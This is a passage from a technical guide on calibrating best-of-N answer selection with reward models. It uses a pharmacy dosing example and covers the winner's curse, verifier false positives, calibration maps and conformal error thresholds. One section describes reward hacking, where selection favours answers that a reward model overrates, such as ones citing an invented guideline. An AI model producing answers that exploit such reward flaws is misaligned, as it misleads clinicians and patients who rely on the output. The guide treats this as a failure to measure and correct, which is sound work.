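| Share of the remaining answers that are correct | 50% | 5% |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated for single answers. Four out of five answers that score 0.85 belong to easy questions, and 95% of those are correct, compared with 45% of the rest. Overall, 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85% of the answers that score 0.85 are correct.

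Now the assistant draws eight answers to each question and returns one with the highest score. An easy question almost always produces at least one answer that scores 0.85, and a hard question does 83% of the time. Hard questions therefore account for 45% of the returned answers that score 0.85, up from 20%. Only 72% of all returned answers with that score are correct, and with 32 answers per question, 70% are.

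In this example, best-of-N still raises the share of questions answered correctly from 50% to 67%, but a score of 0.85 no longer means an 85% chance of being right.

The other seven scores help show how reliable the top-scoring answer is. If seven of the eight answers score 0.85, the question is almost certainly easy, and the returned answer is correct 95% of the time. If only one answer scores 0.85, the question is almost certainly hard, and that answer is correct 45% of the time. The mean score is 0.76 in the first case and 0.23 in the second, but the standard deviation is 0.25 in both, so the spread of scores can't be used to distinguish them.

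### StartLux-Decision and the competing scores

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a family of models that assign probabilities to a list of options, using the 9-billion-parameter version as a verifier. Of the single answers that the verifier gave an 80% to 90% probability of being correct, 92% were correct, so it was slightly too cautious. When the researchers drew 32 answers and kept the one that the same verifier scored highest, only 78% of the winners in that score range were correct.

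The effect also appeared with other verifiers. The researchers tested nine verifiers on arithmetic and reasoning questions, pairing them with various language models. After ordinary calibration on single answers, confidence in the selected answers exceeded their accuracy in 111 of 113 pairings at N = 16. This gap grew with N in all 126 runs.

Zhuang and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, accuracy at a fixed winning score cannot rise with N. Let θ stand for how easy a question is. The assumptions are:

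- At any given score, an answer to an easier question is at least as likely to be correct.
- Answers to easier questions tend to score higher.

Let f(s | θ) be the density of scores for questions of easiness θ, and F(s | θ) the chance that an answer scores below s. For the top score to equal s, one answer must score s and the other N − 1 must score lower, so the density of the top score is:

N × f(s | θ) × F(s | θ)^(N − 1)

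Adding one more answer multiplies the probability density of a winning score s by F(s | θ), apart from a factor that is the same for all questions. Since F is larger for hard questions, they make up a growing share of the cases in which the winner scores s as more answers are added. By the first assumption, s is less trustworthy for hard questions.

To check the first assumption, the researchers took answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier had scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and grouped them by the average score of the competing answers:

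| Average score of the competing answers | Correct answers among those scored 0.8 to 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Low | 75.6% |
| Medium | 93.4% |
| High | 98.3% |

Answers with nearly the same score thus had error rates between 1.7% and 24.4%, depending on the other N − 1 scores, which best-of-N normally discards. The pattern fits the assumption but does not prove it, because the average competing score is only a proxy for how easy the question is. It is strong evidence that the other scores matter, but weaker evidence that the score spread does, because the grouping used their mean.

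### Calibrating the answers that the system returns

Zhuang and colleagues propose policy-aware calibration as a remedy, where "policy" means the rule the system uses to select an answer. Developers run the complete system on questions with known answers and calibrate only the answers it returns. For best-of-N, the researchers fitted a logistic model with four inputs: the winner's stated confidence, the mean score of the candidates, N and log N. They then adjusted its output with a curve that never decreases.

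The reason for the extra inputs is a simple condition. Let q be the stated confidence and T the information that determines whether the system returns an answer. If

P(correct | q, T) = q

then selection cannot disturb the calibration, because q is already right for every value of T. A few summary statistics can only approximate T, so the fitted correction gives no guarantee.

The correction still worked well in 184 settings, which included best-of-N and systems that pass uncertain questions to a larger model or a longer reasoning process. Average confidence ranged from 11.7 percentage points below accuracy to 20.5 points above it before the correction, and from 2.7 points below to 2.1 points above afterwards. For best-of-N with five verifiers and N from 2 to 32, confidence was 0.8 to 14.6 points above accuracy before the correction, and between 1.2 points below and 0.3 points above afterwards.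 The researchers had fitted the correction only at N = 1, 4 and 16.

These gaps are averages over all the answers in a setting, so overconfidence at high scores could cancel out underconfidence at low ones. A pharmacy that releases only high-scoring answers should check the high scores separately. Also, when the researchers applied the correction to datasets they had not fitted it on, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained. A new language model or a different N may require a new fit, and an acceptance threshold set on single answers may also need to be reset.

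Passing uncertain questions to a larger model creates a similar problem, because the larger model receives an unusual selection of questions. In seven pairs of models, where the smaller model passed 30% of decisions to the larger one, the larger model's confidence on those decisions was 2.3 to 8.4 points too high. Calibrating with the smaller model's confidence as an additional input reduced this excess to less than one point.

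### Why more answers cannot compensate for a verifier's mistakes

Some systems use a verifier that passes or rejects each answer, and return one of those that pass. Suppose the verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the language model's answers to a question are correct, then 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of all answers are correct and pass, and 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% are wrong and pass. An answer that passes therefore has a 27/34 = 79% chance of being correct. If only 5% of the model's answers are correct, that chance falls to 4.5/14 = 32%.

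Drawing more answers changes neither percentage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let a be the chance that an answer is correct and passes, and s the chance that an answer passes at all. If the system picks at random among the answers that pass, the chance that it returns a correct one is:

S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of passing answers that are correct, and it sets a ceiling. For the question with a 5% success rate:

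| N | At least one answer is correct | System returns a correct answer | System returns a wrong answer | System abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 34% | 23% | 48% | 30% |
| 64 | 96% | 32% | 68% | 0% |

The system usually abstains on this hard question when it has a single attempt, but with 64 attempts it almost never abstains, and it returns a wrong dose about two-thirds of the time. A developer who looked only at the second column would conclude that the system had nearly solved the problem.

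In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how often programs that pass a verifier are wrong. The verifier was a benchmark's own unit tests, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which of the passing programs were correct. Weaker language models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. If that share is large enough, a weak model with unlimited attempts does worse than a strong model with one. The models in the study are now old, but the argument applies to any verifier that sometimes passes a wrong answer.

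The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of up to 8. They drew 200 programs per task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and computed the average reward for each permitted number of attempts. Even with no penalty for computation, the number of attempts with the highest average reward was often below ten, and sometimes zero. Easy tasks produce a passing program early, so later attempts mostly add programs for hard tasks, where passing is weaker evidence that a program is correct.

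The pharmacy example shows the same pattern. If half of the questions have a success rate of 30% and half have one of 5%, going from 8 to 64 attempts lets the system answer more of them, but only 37% of the additional answers are correct. The threshold of 0.85 used earlier implies that a wrong answer does about 5.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Even the 79% on easier questions is below that threshold, so the best number of attempts is zero.

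Running the verifier repeatedly does not always help either. Suppose that one in eight wrong answers is plausible enough to pass the verifier 80% of the time, while the rest never pass. A single run then passes 10% of wrong answers on average. Taking the majority result over many runs passes all the plausible wrong answers, which make up 12.5% of wrong answers. It also passes every correct answer, provided that each had a 90% chance of passing a single run. For the question with a 30% success rate, the share of passing answers that are correct falls from 79% to 77%.

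Iyengar shows that this happens whenever repeated judging increases passes of wrong answers by a larger factor than passes of correct answers. Language models acting as judges met this condition on a set of competition mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of difficult science questions.

A solution can also contain mistakes when its final answer is correct. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions whose final answers were right. Many contained flawed reasoning, and sampling more solutions did not noticeably reduce the problem. If the pharmacy's developers label an answer as correct whenever the dose matches, they will also count doses the model reached by a mistaken calculation, which may give the wrong dose for the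 next patient.

### Reward hacking

Drawing more answers can cause overconfidence or stop improving accuracy. It can also lower accuracy, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model scores too highly. This is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. Suppose that 1% of the language model's answers cite an invented guideline, and that the reward model scores these above all others. The system then returns such an answer 1% of the time with one draw, 8% with eight draws and 47% with 64.

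Iyengar gives a formula for the accuracy of best-of-N when scores fall into ordered bins. Let R(b) be the share of answers that score in bin b or lower, and acc(b) the share of answers in bin b that are correct:

P(correct) = Σ (R(b)^N − R(b − 1)^N) × acc(b)

The expression in brackets is the chance that the top score falls in bin b. Here is an invented question for which the highest scores are less trustworthy than the middle ones:

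| Score | Share of answers | Correct in this bin |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% |
| Middle | 45% | 60% |
| High | 5% | 40% |

Accuracy rises from 39% with one answer to 54% with four. It then falls to 49% with 16 answers and 41% with 64, because the winner increasingly comes from the top bin. As N grows, accuracy approaches 40%, the accuracy in that bin. Accuracy at large N therefore depends on how reliable the verifier's highest scores are, and developers usually have few labelled examples in that range.

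In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how best-of-N sampling overoptimises an imperfect reward as N grows, according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026). That paper also argues that selection harms calibration even with a noiseless verifier, so overconfidence and reward hacking need not occur together.

Accuracy can begin to fall at a very small N. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, used several signals of correctness to choose among up to 32 solutions to school mathematics problems. One was a probe, a small classifier applied to the language model's internal states. When the probe chose among solutions from Qwen3-4B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and then fell by 3.3 percentage points. With Qwen3.5-4B, the same kind of probe improved accuracy steadily, by 7.7 points in total, but accuracy under a signal based on the solutions' wording fell 5.7 points from its peak. The samples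 had only 149 and 243 problems, so the ranking of the signals is uncertain.

Overconfidence and reward hacking need different fixes. A developer can correct overconfidence by recalibrating on returned answers, which keeps the better answers that best-of-N provides. If reward hacking makes accuracy fall as N grows, recalibration only lowers the reported confidence to match, so the developer needs a smaller N or a better reward model. The developer can tell which problem the system has by plotting the accuracy of returned answers against N on questions with known answers.

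### The same bias in answer agreement

Choosing the most frequent answer produces a winner's curse even without a reward model. Suppose the language model gives each of two doses half the time. In eight answers, the more frequent dose averages a 64% share, because the system picks whichever happened to come up more often.

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes this bias by using separate samples to choose the answer and to measure its frequency. The method finds the most common answer in one set of samples, then counts how often that answer appears in a second set. In the example, the second count averages 50%, the true frequency.

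Both methods were tested on five commercial language models and three sets of factual questions, with 50 answers per question. Using separate samples lowered the expected calibration error in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020, leaving an error of 0.17 to 0.67. Most of the overconfidence therefore came from models repeating the same wrong answer, which separate samples cannot correct.

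In the pharmacy example, fresh samples can show whether the language model usually gives the returned dose, but not whether the reward model overrated that answer, because rescoring the same text reproduces the same error. A second reward model that wasn't used to select the answer is a better check on the score, to the extent that the two models' errors are independent.

### Scoring all the answers together

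The competing answers can also inform the scores from the start. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a verifier that reads the language model's internal representations of all N answers at once. It also receives the share of answers that agree with each candidate, and outputs a probability of correctness for each one. For comparison, the researchers trained a verifier with the same design that sees only one answer at a time. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, best-of-N accuracy was:

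| N | Verifier that sees one answer | Verifier that sees all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 49.0% | 51.5% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The single-answer verifier did worse with 64 answers than with 16, while the joint verifier kept improving. Joint scoring also helped with calibration. Between N = 4 and N = 64 on the MATH problems, the Brier score of the returned answers rose by a third with the single-answer verifier and stayed about the same with the joint one.

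The joint verifier was still not well calibrated. At N = 64, the expected calibration error of its returned answers ranged from 0.07 to 0.17 across the five problem sets. On AMC12 and AIME, its Brier score was also worse at N = 64 than at N = 4. All the experiments used mathematics problems. The method also needs the language model's internal states, which a pharmacy that rents a commercial model usually cannot obtain. Policy-aware calibration needs only the scores and a set of questions with known answers.

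## Turning scores and spread into a calibrated probability

To decide whether to release the answer, the developer needs the probability that it is correct. A top score of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1.78 do not provide that probability, so the developer has to use graded answers to learn how the two relate to correctness.

### Collecting and grading the answers

1. Collect questions like those the system will meet in use. For the pharmacy, these would be real questions from the past year, not exam questions.
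2. Run the complete system on them, with the language model, reward model, prompt, temperature and N that it will have in use. Save all N scores with each returned answer.
3. Have pharmacists grade the returned answers without seeing the scores.
4. Divide the questions at random into two parts.
5. On the first part, fit a map, which is a formula or table that turns the saved signals into a probability.
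6. On the second part, compare these probabilities with the grades.

The choice of calibration questions matters because a map fitted to one dataset may not transfer to another. Terven and colleagues applied a verifier calibrated on TriviaQA to NQ-Open and released only answers with a predicted probability of being correct above 0.85. About a third of the released answers were wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate, fewer than 15% would have been wrong.

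The map from scores to probabilities has to be fitted on output from the complete best-of-N system because, as work on policy-aware calibration shows, a map fitted on single answers is overconfident about the answers selected by best-of-N. Process reward models add another problem, described by Qiao and colleagues, which is a mismatch between the language model used to produce the training labels and the one in use. More training data for the reward model cannot remove this mismatch, and a developer who replaces the language model needs to fit a new map.

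Automatic grading can distort the labels used for calibration. Terven and colleagues checked their text matching by having a person review 150 responses with help from ChatGPT. The reviewer judged 40 responses correct that the matching had marked wrong, but found no errors among the 64 it had marked correct. They chose the sample to cover particular cases, so 40 in 150 is not a general error rate. Still, a map fitted to such labels would underestimate the probability that a response is correct.

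If graded answers are scarce, the developer can use each one for both fitting and testing. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) divides the answers into ten parts, fits the map on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this for every part. Each answer's probability therefore comes from a map fitted without that answer's grade.

### Choosing the inputs

| Signal | Prompt A | Prompt B | What it can add |
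|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 2.4 | 3.1 | How good the returned answer looks |
| Mean score | 2.2 | 0.85 | How easy the question seems |
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 1.78 | Whether the answers differ in score |
| Top-two gap | 0.1 | 0.2 | Whether the winner had a close rival |
| Answer agreement | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | How often the model gives the same dose |

For the agreement figures, we assume that all the answers to prompt A give the same dose and that only the three best answers to prompt B agree.

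For a multiple-choice task, Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, combine a score's level with its standing among the other scores for the same question. They point out that scores of 0.91 and 0.86 support different conclusions when the remaining scores are near 0.9 than when they are near 0.2. Their inputs include a score's rank and its distance from the top score. Those two inputs are useless for best-of-N because the returned answer always has the top score, so the gap between the top two scores has to replace them.

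Agreement between sampled answers is worth including as an input. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested it on 36 combinations of language model and question set in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. The share of 100 further answers that agreed with the first had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.655 for word probabilities and 0.635 for stated confidence. Eight answers would give a rougher estimate of agreement than 100.

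Each extra input requires more graded answers. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per input. If 20% of the pharmacy's answers are wrong, a model with five inputs needs 50 wrong answers, and therefore about 250 graded answers in total.

### Choosing the map

| Map | Probability of being correct | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | sigmoid(a × score + b) | A few hundred |
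| Logistic regression | sigmoid(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …) | A few hundred, more with each input |
| Histogram binning | Share correct among answers in the same score range | About 100 per range |
| Isotonic regression | A step function of the score that never falls | About 1,000 |

These numbers are rough guides. If 85 of the 100 graded answers in a range are correct, the 95% interval for the true share of correct answers still runs from about 78% to 92%.

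Platt scaling is logistic regression with one input. If the score is already a probability q, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* applies the formula to the log-odds of q, so that a = 1 and b = 0 leave a calibrated score unchanged. Other fitted values show how the score was miscalibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found a = 1.04 for a model trained to judge correctness, whose log-odds needed little more than a shift, and a = 0.72 for another judge, whose log-odds were too extreme. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that leaves out b, so it can't change a score of 0.5, even if only 20% of the answers with that score are correct.

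Isotonic regression sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has a lower share of correct answers. If four equally large groups are 60%, 75%, 70% and 90% correct, the middle two merge at 72.5%. Isotonic regression can fit curves that a sigmoid cannot, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that it needs more data to avoid fitting noise. The choice of method matters less with large calibration sets. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or histogram binning changed the calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

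*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by the share of its claims that pass checks against databases and physical laws. This score does not come from a reward model, but it needs calibrating in the same way. On 484 test answers, 81% of them correct, the raw score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.111. Platt scaling reduced this to 0.060 and isotonic regression to 0.088. This is weak evidence that Platt scaling works better, because ECE is noisy on a test set this small. With 80% of answers correct and ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would have an ECE of around 0.04 by chance.

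Calibrating a single score does not help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores if a is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). When Terven and colleagues calibrated the original model's estimate of its own correctness, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, but the AUROC stayed at 0.779. Few of the calibrated probabilities were high, so at a threshold of 0.85 the system released only two of 2,000 answers. Their verifier, a better signal, released 21% at the same threshold, and 11% of those were wrong.

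More calibration labels do not make up for a weak signal. On one benchmark, the correctness judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* gave better probabilities with no calibration labels than either of two alternatives did with 1,600.

### Level and spread together

A map with several inputs can change the order, because it may rank a question with a lower top score above one with a higher top score. This is how the spread could improve a release decision. Its effect should depend on the level of the scores. If most answers score high, a wide spread means that some answers are bad. If most score low, a wide spread means that at least one answer stands out, which is better than eight equally poor ones. The developer can allow for this by including the product of the two signals:

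z = b₀ + b₁ × mean + b₂ × SD + b₃ × mean × SD

p = sigmoid(z)

Suppose that fitting this to the pharmacy's graded answers gives b₀ = −2, b₁ = 1.5, b₂ = 0.8 and b₃ = −0.5. For prompt A, z = −2 + 3.3 + 0.10 − 0.14 = 1.26, so p is 78%. For prompt B, z = −2 + 1.28 + 1.42 − 0.76 = −0.06, so p is 49%. Swapping the two spreads gives two more cases:

| | SD 0.13 | SD 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2.2 | 78% (prompt A) | 68% |
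| Mean 0.85 | 34% | 49% (prompt B) |

A wider spread lowers the probability in the first row and raises it in the second. The direction changes at a mean of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Without the product of mean and spread, the formula would move the probability in the same direction at every mean as the spread widened. A single cut-off on the spread has the same limitation. At a threshold of 0.85, the assistant would abstain on both prompts.

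These coefficients are invented, and real data may give the spread a coefficient near zero. The developer should fit the map with and without the spread, and keep the spread only if it improves the Brier score on the test data. The formula also doesn't account for whether prompt A's eight answers give the same dose or eight different ones, so agreement among the answers should be another input.

### Calibrating a process reward model

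Park and colleagues calibrated process reward models by retraining them slightly. They took 500 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and had a language model write eight solutions to each. They then used the standard method to label each partial solution, having the same model continue it eight times and recording the success rate. At 20 steps per solution, this takes 640,000 continuations, but it needs no human graders because the answers are known.

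The retrained model predicts three quantiles of the success rate: 10%, 50% and 90%. For a quantile β, a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the loss is:

loss = β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, predicting 0.7 when the success rate is 0.5 gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while predicting 0.3 gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Because the loss is nine times as large for an overestimate as for an underestimate of the same size, the model learns a conservative estimate that the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time. With β = 0.5, the two losses are equal and the model learns the median.

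Park and colleagues repeated this for six language models and tested the median predictions on MATH500, which resembles the calibration problems, and on 60 harder problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. With the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, ECE was:

| Language model | MATH500, raw | MATH500, calibrated | AIME, raw | AIME, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
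| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning did worse than the retrained reward model, especially on AIME. They use only the score, while the retrained model also uses the problem and the steps so far, so it can give a lower estimate when the problem looks hard. Suppose a raw score of 0.9 means an 85% chance of success on a MATH problem but only 15% on an AIME problem. A map fitted on MATH would convert 0.9 to 0.85 for both. Such maps did help with weak language models, whose scores were nearly all too high.

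A pharmacy could do something similar with fewer resources by adding the question type to a logistic map or fitting a separate map for each type. Because AIME is also competition mathematics, the result does not show that retraining on one subject would calibrate scores in another. These probabilities estimate whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, not whether the best-of-N winner is correct.

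### What miscalibration costs

Park and colleagues then used the estimates to decide how many answers to draw. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for at least one success with probability C is:

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

At C = 0.99, this gives one answer for p = 0.99, seven for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1. The system allowed at most 64. It estimated p from the question alone, before the language model had written anything, and the calibrated version used the cautious 10% quantile. The original reward model still chose the winner in every case, so calibration affected only the number of draws. On MATH500, accuracy was:

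| Language model | One answer | Always 64 | N from raw scores | N from calibrated scores | Share of the 64 draws used after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

With raw scores, the system drew an average of 1.04 answers per question, so it lost almost all the benefit of best-of-N. The reward model must have assigned nearly every question at least a 99% chance of success. The number of draws was the same for all six language models, because the raw estimate for a question does not depend on which model will answer it.

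On AIME, the calibrated system used 91% to 100% of the permitted draws, so it saved few. It was more accurate than a single run with 64 answers for three language models and less accurate for the other three, but 60 problems are too few to conclude much from these differences.

A reward model can be well calibrated but poor at selecting answers. Park and colleagues found that a second reward model, ReasonEval, was fairly well calibrated from the start, yet with R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, its best-of-64 choices were right only 62.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a single answer.

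### Learning every quantile at once

Quantile regression requires the developer to fix the quantiles before training, and the model can make contradictory predictions, such as a 90% quantile below its own 10% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* avoids both problems with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible. For a single number such as a success rate, the optimal way never reverses the order of two values, so the learned function gives a value for every quantile level, and that value never decreases as the level rises. The function also depends on the reward model's internal representation of the problem and the solution so far.

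With the same reward model as in the table of ECE values, optimal transport cut ECE on AIME by 52% on average, compared with 25% for simple quantile regression. But the remaining errors were large. For R1-Qwen-7B, optimal transport lowered ECE from 0.77 to 0.42, about the same as the 0.43 from simple quantile regression. Park and colleagues reported 0.07 with the same language model and reward model, after retraining part of the latter. The two papers also report different ECE values before calibration, so their results are not directly comparable, but they are no reason to prefer optimal transport to Park and colleagues' earlier method.

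With another reward model, Shepherd, the method worsened calibration on AIME by an average of 48%. According to the paper, this happened because calibration cannot recover useful estimates from a reward model that ranks unreliably. A developer should therefore also check the raw scores on the test data, and keep them if they do better than the calibrated ones.

### Low calibration error without useful information

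If 80% of the pharmacy's answers are correct, predicting 0.80 for every answer gives a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But these predictions can't help choose which answers to release, because a threshold of 0.75 releases all of them and a threshold of 0.85 releases none.

A low solve rate may explain the most impressive figure in Park and colleagues' results, the ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME. The language model solved only 0.4% of the problems per attempt, so a predictor that always returned zero would have had about the same ECE.

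A less useful signal can also have a lower ECE. Zollo and colleagues recalibrated word probabilities and got an average ECE of 0.069, with an AUROC of 0.647 and a Brier score of 0.167. Agreement among 100 answers had a higher ECE, 0.090, but a better AUROC, 0.836, and a better Brier score, 0.125. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reduced a small model's ECE from 0.181 to 0.014 with a logistic map of three confidence signals. Adding signals based on the order of the answer options raised ECE to 0.025 but improved the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.204.

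The developer can guard against this by comparing the map's Brier score with that of a constant prediction. If a share m of the answers is correct, always predicting m gives a Brier score of m(1 − m). For Polat and colleagues' test answers, this is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154. Their calibrated score had a Brier score of 0.111, which is 28% lower, so it carried information about individual answers.

Easy test questions can also hide poor calibration, because a signal that is always high looks calibrated when nearly every answer is right. Zollo and colleagues found that the ECE of word probabilities and stated confidence rose substantially as accuracy fell.

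### Averages that hide a subgroup

Polat and colleagues sorted chemical compounds by how well known they are. Without the verifier, language models gave a wrong molecular formula for 0% of the best-known compounds and 58% of the most recent ones, with 22% wrong overall. A constant confidence of 78% would therefore be calibrated on average but far too high for the most recent compounds, where only 42% of the formulas were right. The agreement signal in Zollo and colleagues' experiments was also calibrated unevenly, with a lower ECE on mathematics (0.037) than on general questions (0.144).

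The pharmacy should therefore decide in advance which groups matter, such as children, patients with kidney disease and newly approved drugs, and test the map on each. Testing each group requires more labels than testing the overall average. If 5% of 1,000 graded answers concern children, only 50 are available for that test, and an observed accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Grading extra questions from the small groups narrows that margin, but the developer then has to weight the answers by how common each group is before computing an overall figure.

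## Setting an acceptance threshold with an error guarantee

A calibrated probability describes one answer at a time. A hospital may also want to limit the share of released answers that are wrong (the selective error), for example to at most 5% of the doses the assistant releases. Selective answering can provide such a limit by releasing an answer only if its score reaches a cut-off and abstaining otherwise. The developer uses graded answers to find a cut-off that very probably keeps the selective error within the limit.

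Let α be the limit on selective error, and let δ be the risk that an unlucky set of graded answers leads to a cut-off with selective error above α. With α = 5% and δ = 5%, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of released answers are wrong.

### Testing one cut-off

Suppose that the developer fixes a cut-off of 0.90 and runs the complete system on 1,000 new questions. It releases 200 answers, and pharmacists find four of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but a cut-off with a true rate of 5% could also produce only four errors by luck. At a true rate of α, the chance of at most e errors among m released answers is:

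P(at most e errors) = Σ C(m, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)^(m − i), for i from 0 to e

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of m. With four errors in 200 answers, the chance is 2.6%, which is below δ, so the cut-off passes. With five errors it would be 6.2%, so the cut-off would fail.

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit expresses the same test as an error rate. It is the true error rate at which the chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is exactly δ. A cut-off passes if this limit is no higher than α. For four errors in 200 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 4.5%.

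Balaji found no reason to prefer other formulas for the upper limit when answers are simply right or wrong. Neither of two alternatives let the system answer more questions than Clopper–Pearson did in any of 21 pairings of seven small language models with three signals of correctness.

### Searching for the best cut-off

A developer usually wants the lowest cut-off that passes, because it releases the most answers. Here are invented results for four cut-offs on the same 1,000 questions:

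| Cut-off | Released | Wrong | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 8 | 3.4% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 18 | 38% |

Testing four cut-offs makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of cut-offs, so each would have to pass at 1.25%, and none of them does.

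The developer can avoid this loss by fixing the cut-offs and their order before seeing any grades, then testing each at the full 5%, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. In the table, this selects 0.85. The risk of selecting a bad cut-off is still at most 5% for the whole search, because the developer would have to pass the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The cut-off of 0.80 fails even though only 4.5% of its answers were wrong, because 18 errors in 400 are weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

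The search must not start too high. A cut-off of 0.99 that released only 30 answers would fail even if all of them were correct, because a system with a 5% error rate gets 30 out of 30 right 21% of the time. Balaji therefore starts at a cut-off that releases enough answers to make passing possible. On school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 graded problems per model and a limit of three quarters of the model's own error rate, this gave an average coverage of 16%, compared with 5% when dividing δ among up to 20 cut-offs.

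*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses an early version of this approach, which searches for the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. With 1,000 graded answers, it tests ten cut-offs, each at δ/10. Halving works well if a stricter cut-off always lowers the selective error, but a stricter cut-off may not. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong, the strictest cut-off, which accepts only that answer, has an error rate of 100%. A reward model whose highest scores are its least trustworthy would cause this problem, but the fixed sequence would remain valid.

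### Using the spread as the ranking signal

The test depends only on which answers a cut-off releases, so a developer can rank answers by any signal. A developer who believes that a narrow spread means a correct answer could release answers when the standard deviation of the reward scores is below some value. If narrow spreads often accompany shared mistakes, those mistakes will appear in the graded answers and no cut-off will pass. A poor signal therefore mostly reduces the share of answers released.

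The logistic map from mean score, standard deviation and their product is a better candidate because it accounts for the level of the scores. The developer must fit the map on different questions from those used to set the cut-off. Otherwise the map will already have adapted to the errors in those questions, and the test will count too few errors. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that the guarantee holds for any combination of signals that the developer fits on separate data and then leaves unchanged.

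The same work suggests that combining signals helps little. A logistic combination of up to six scores, including answer agreement and word probabilities, raised AUROC in 23 of 34 cases, with an average gain of 0.004 across all 34. It never produced a passing cut-off where each score had failed individually. Agreement alone was the best score on seven of eight datasets. Neither Kotte nor Balaji tested the spread of reward scores, so its effect on coverage is unknown.

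### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the error rate averaged over all released answers. Like average calibration, it can hold even when the error rate is high for a group such as children. A tenfold overdose also counts the same as a harmless rounding error. The pharmacy can set separate limits for particular groups or for dangerous errors only, but each limit needs its own test and enough graded answers.

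The guarantee also does not cover the questions on which the system abstains. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sends those to a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a more specialised model. In the pharmacy they go to the pharmacist, whose error rate the guarantee does not limit.

The binomial formula assumes that the graded questions are independent draws from the same population as the questions the system will face in use. Ten rewordings of one question therefore do not count as ten cases. For this reason, Balaji uses only one solution per problem. The system must also be the same during grading and in use, including N and the rule that picks the winning response.

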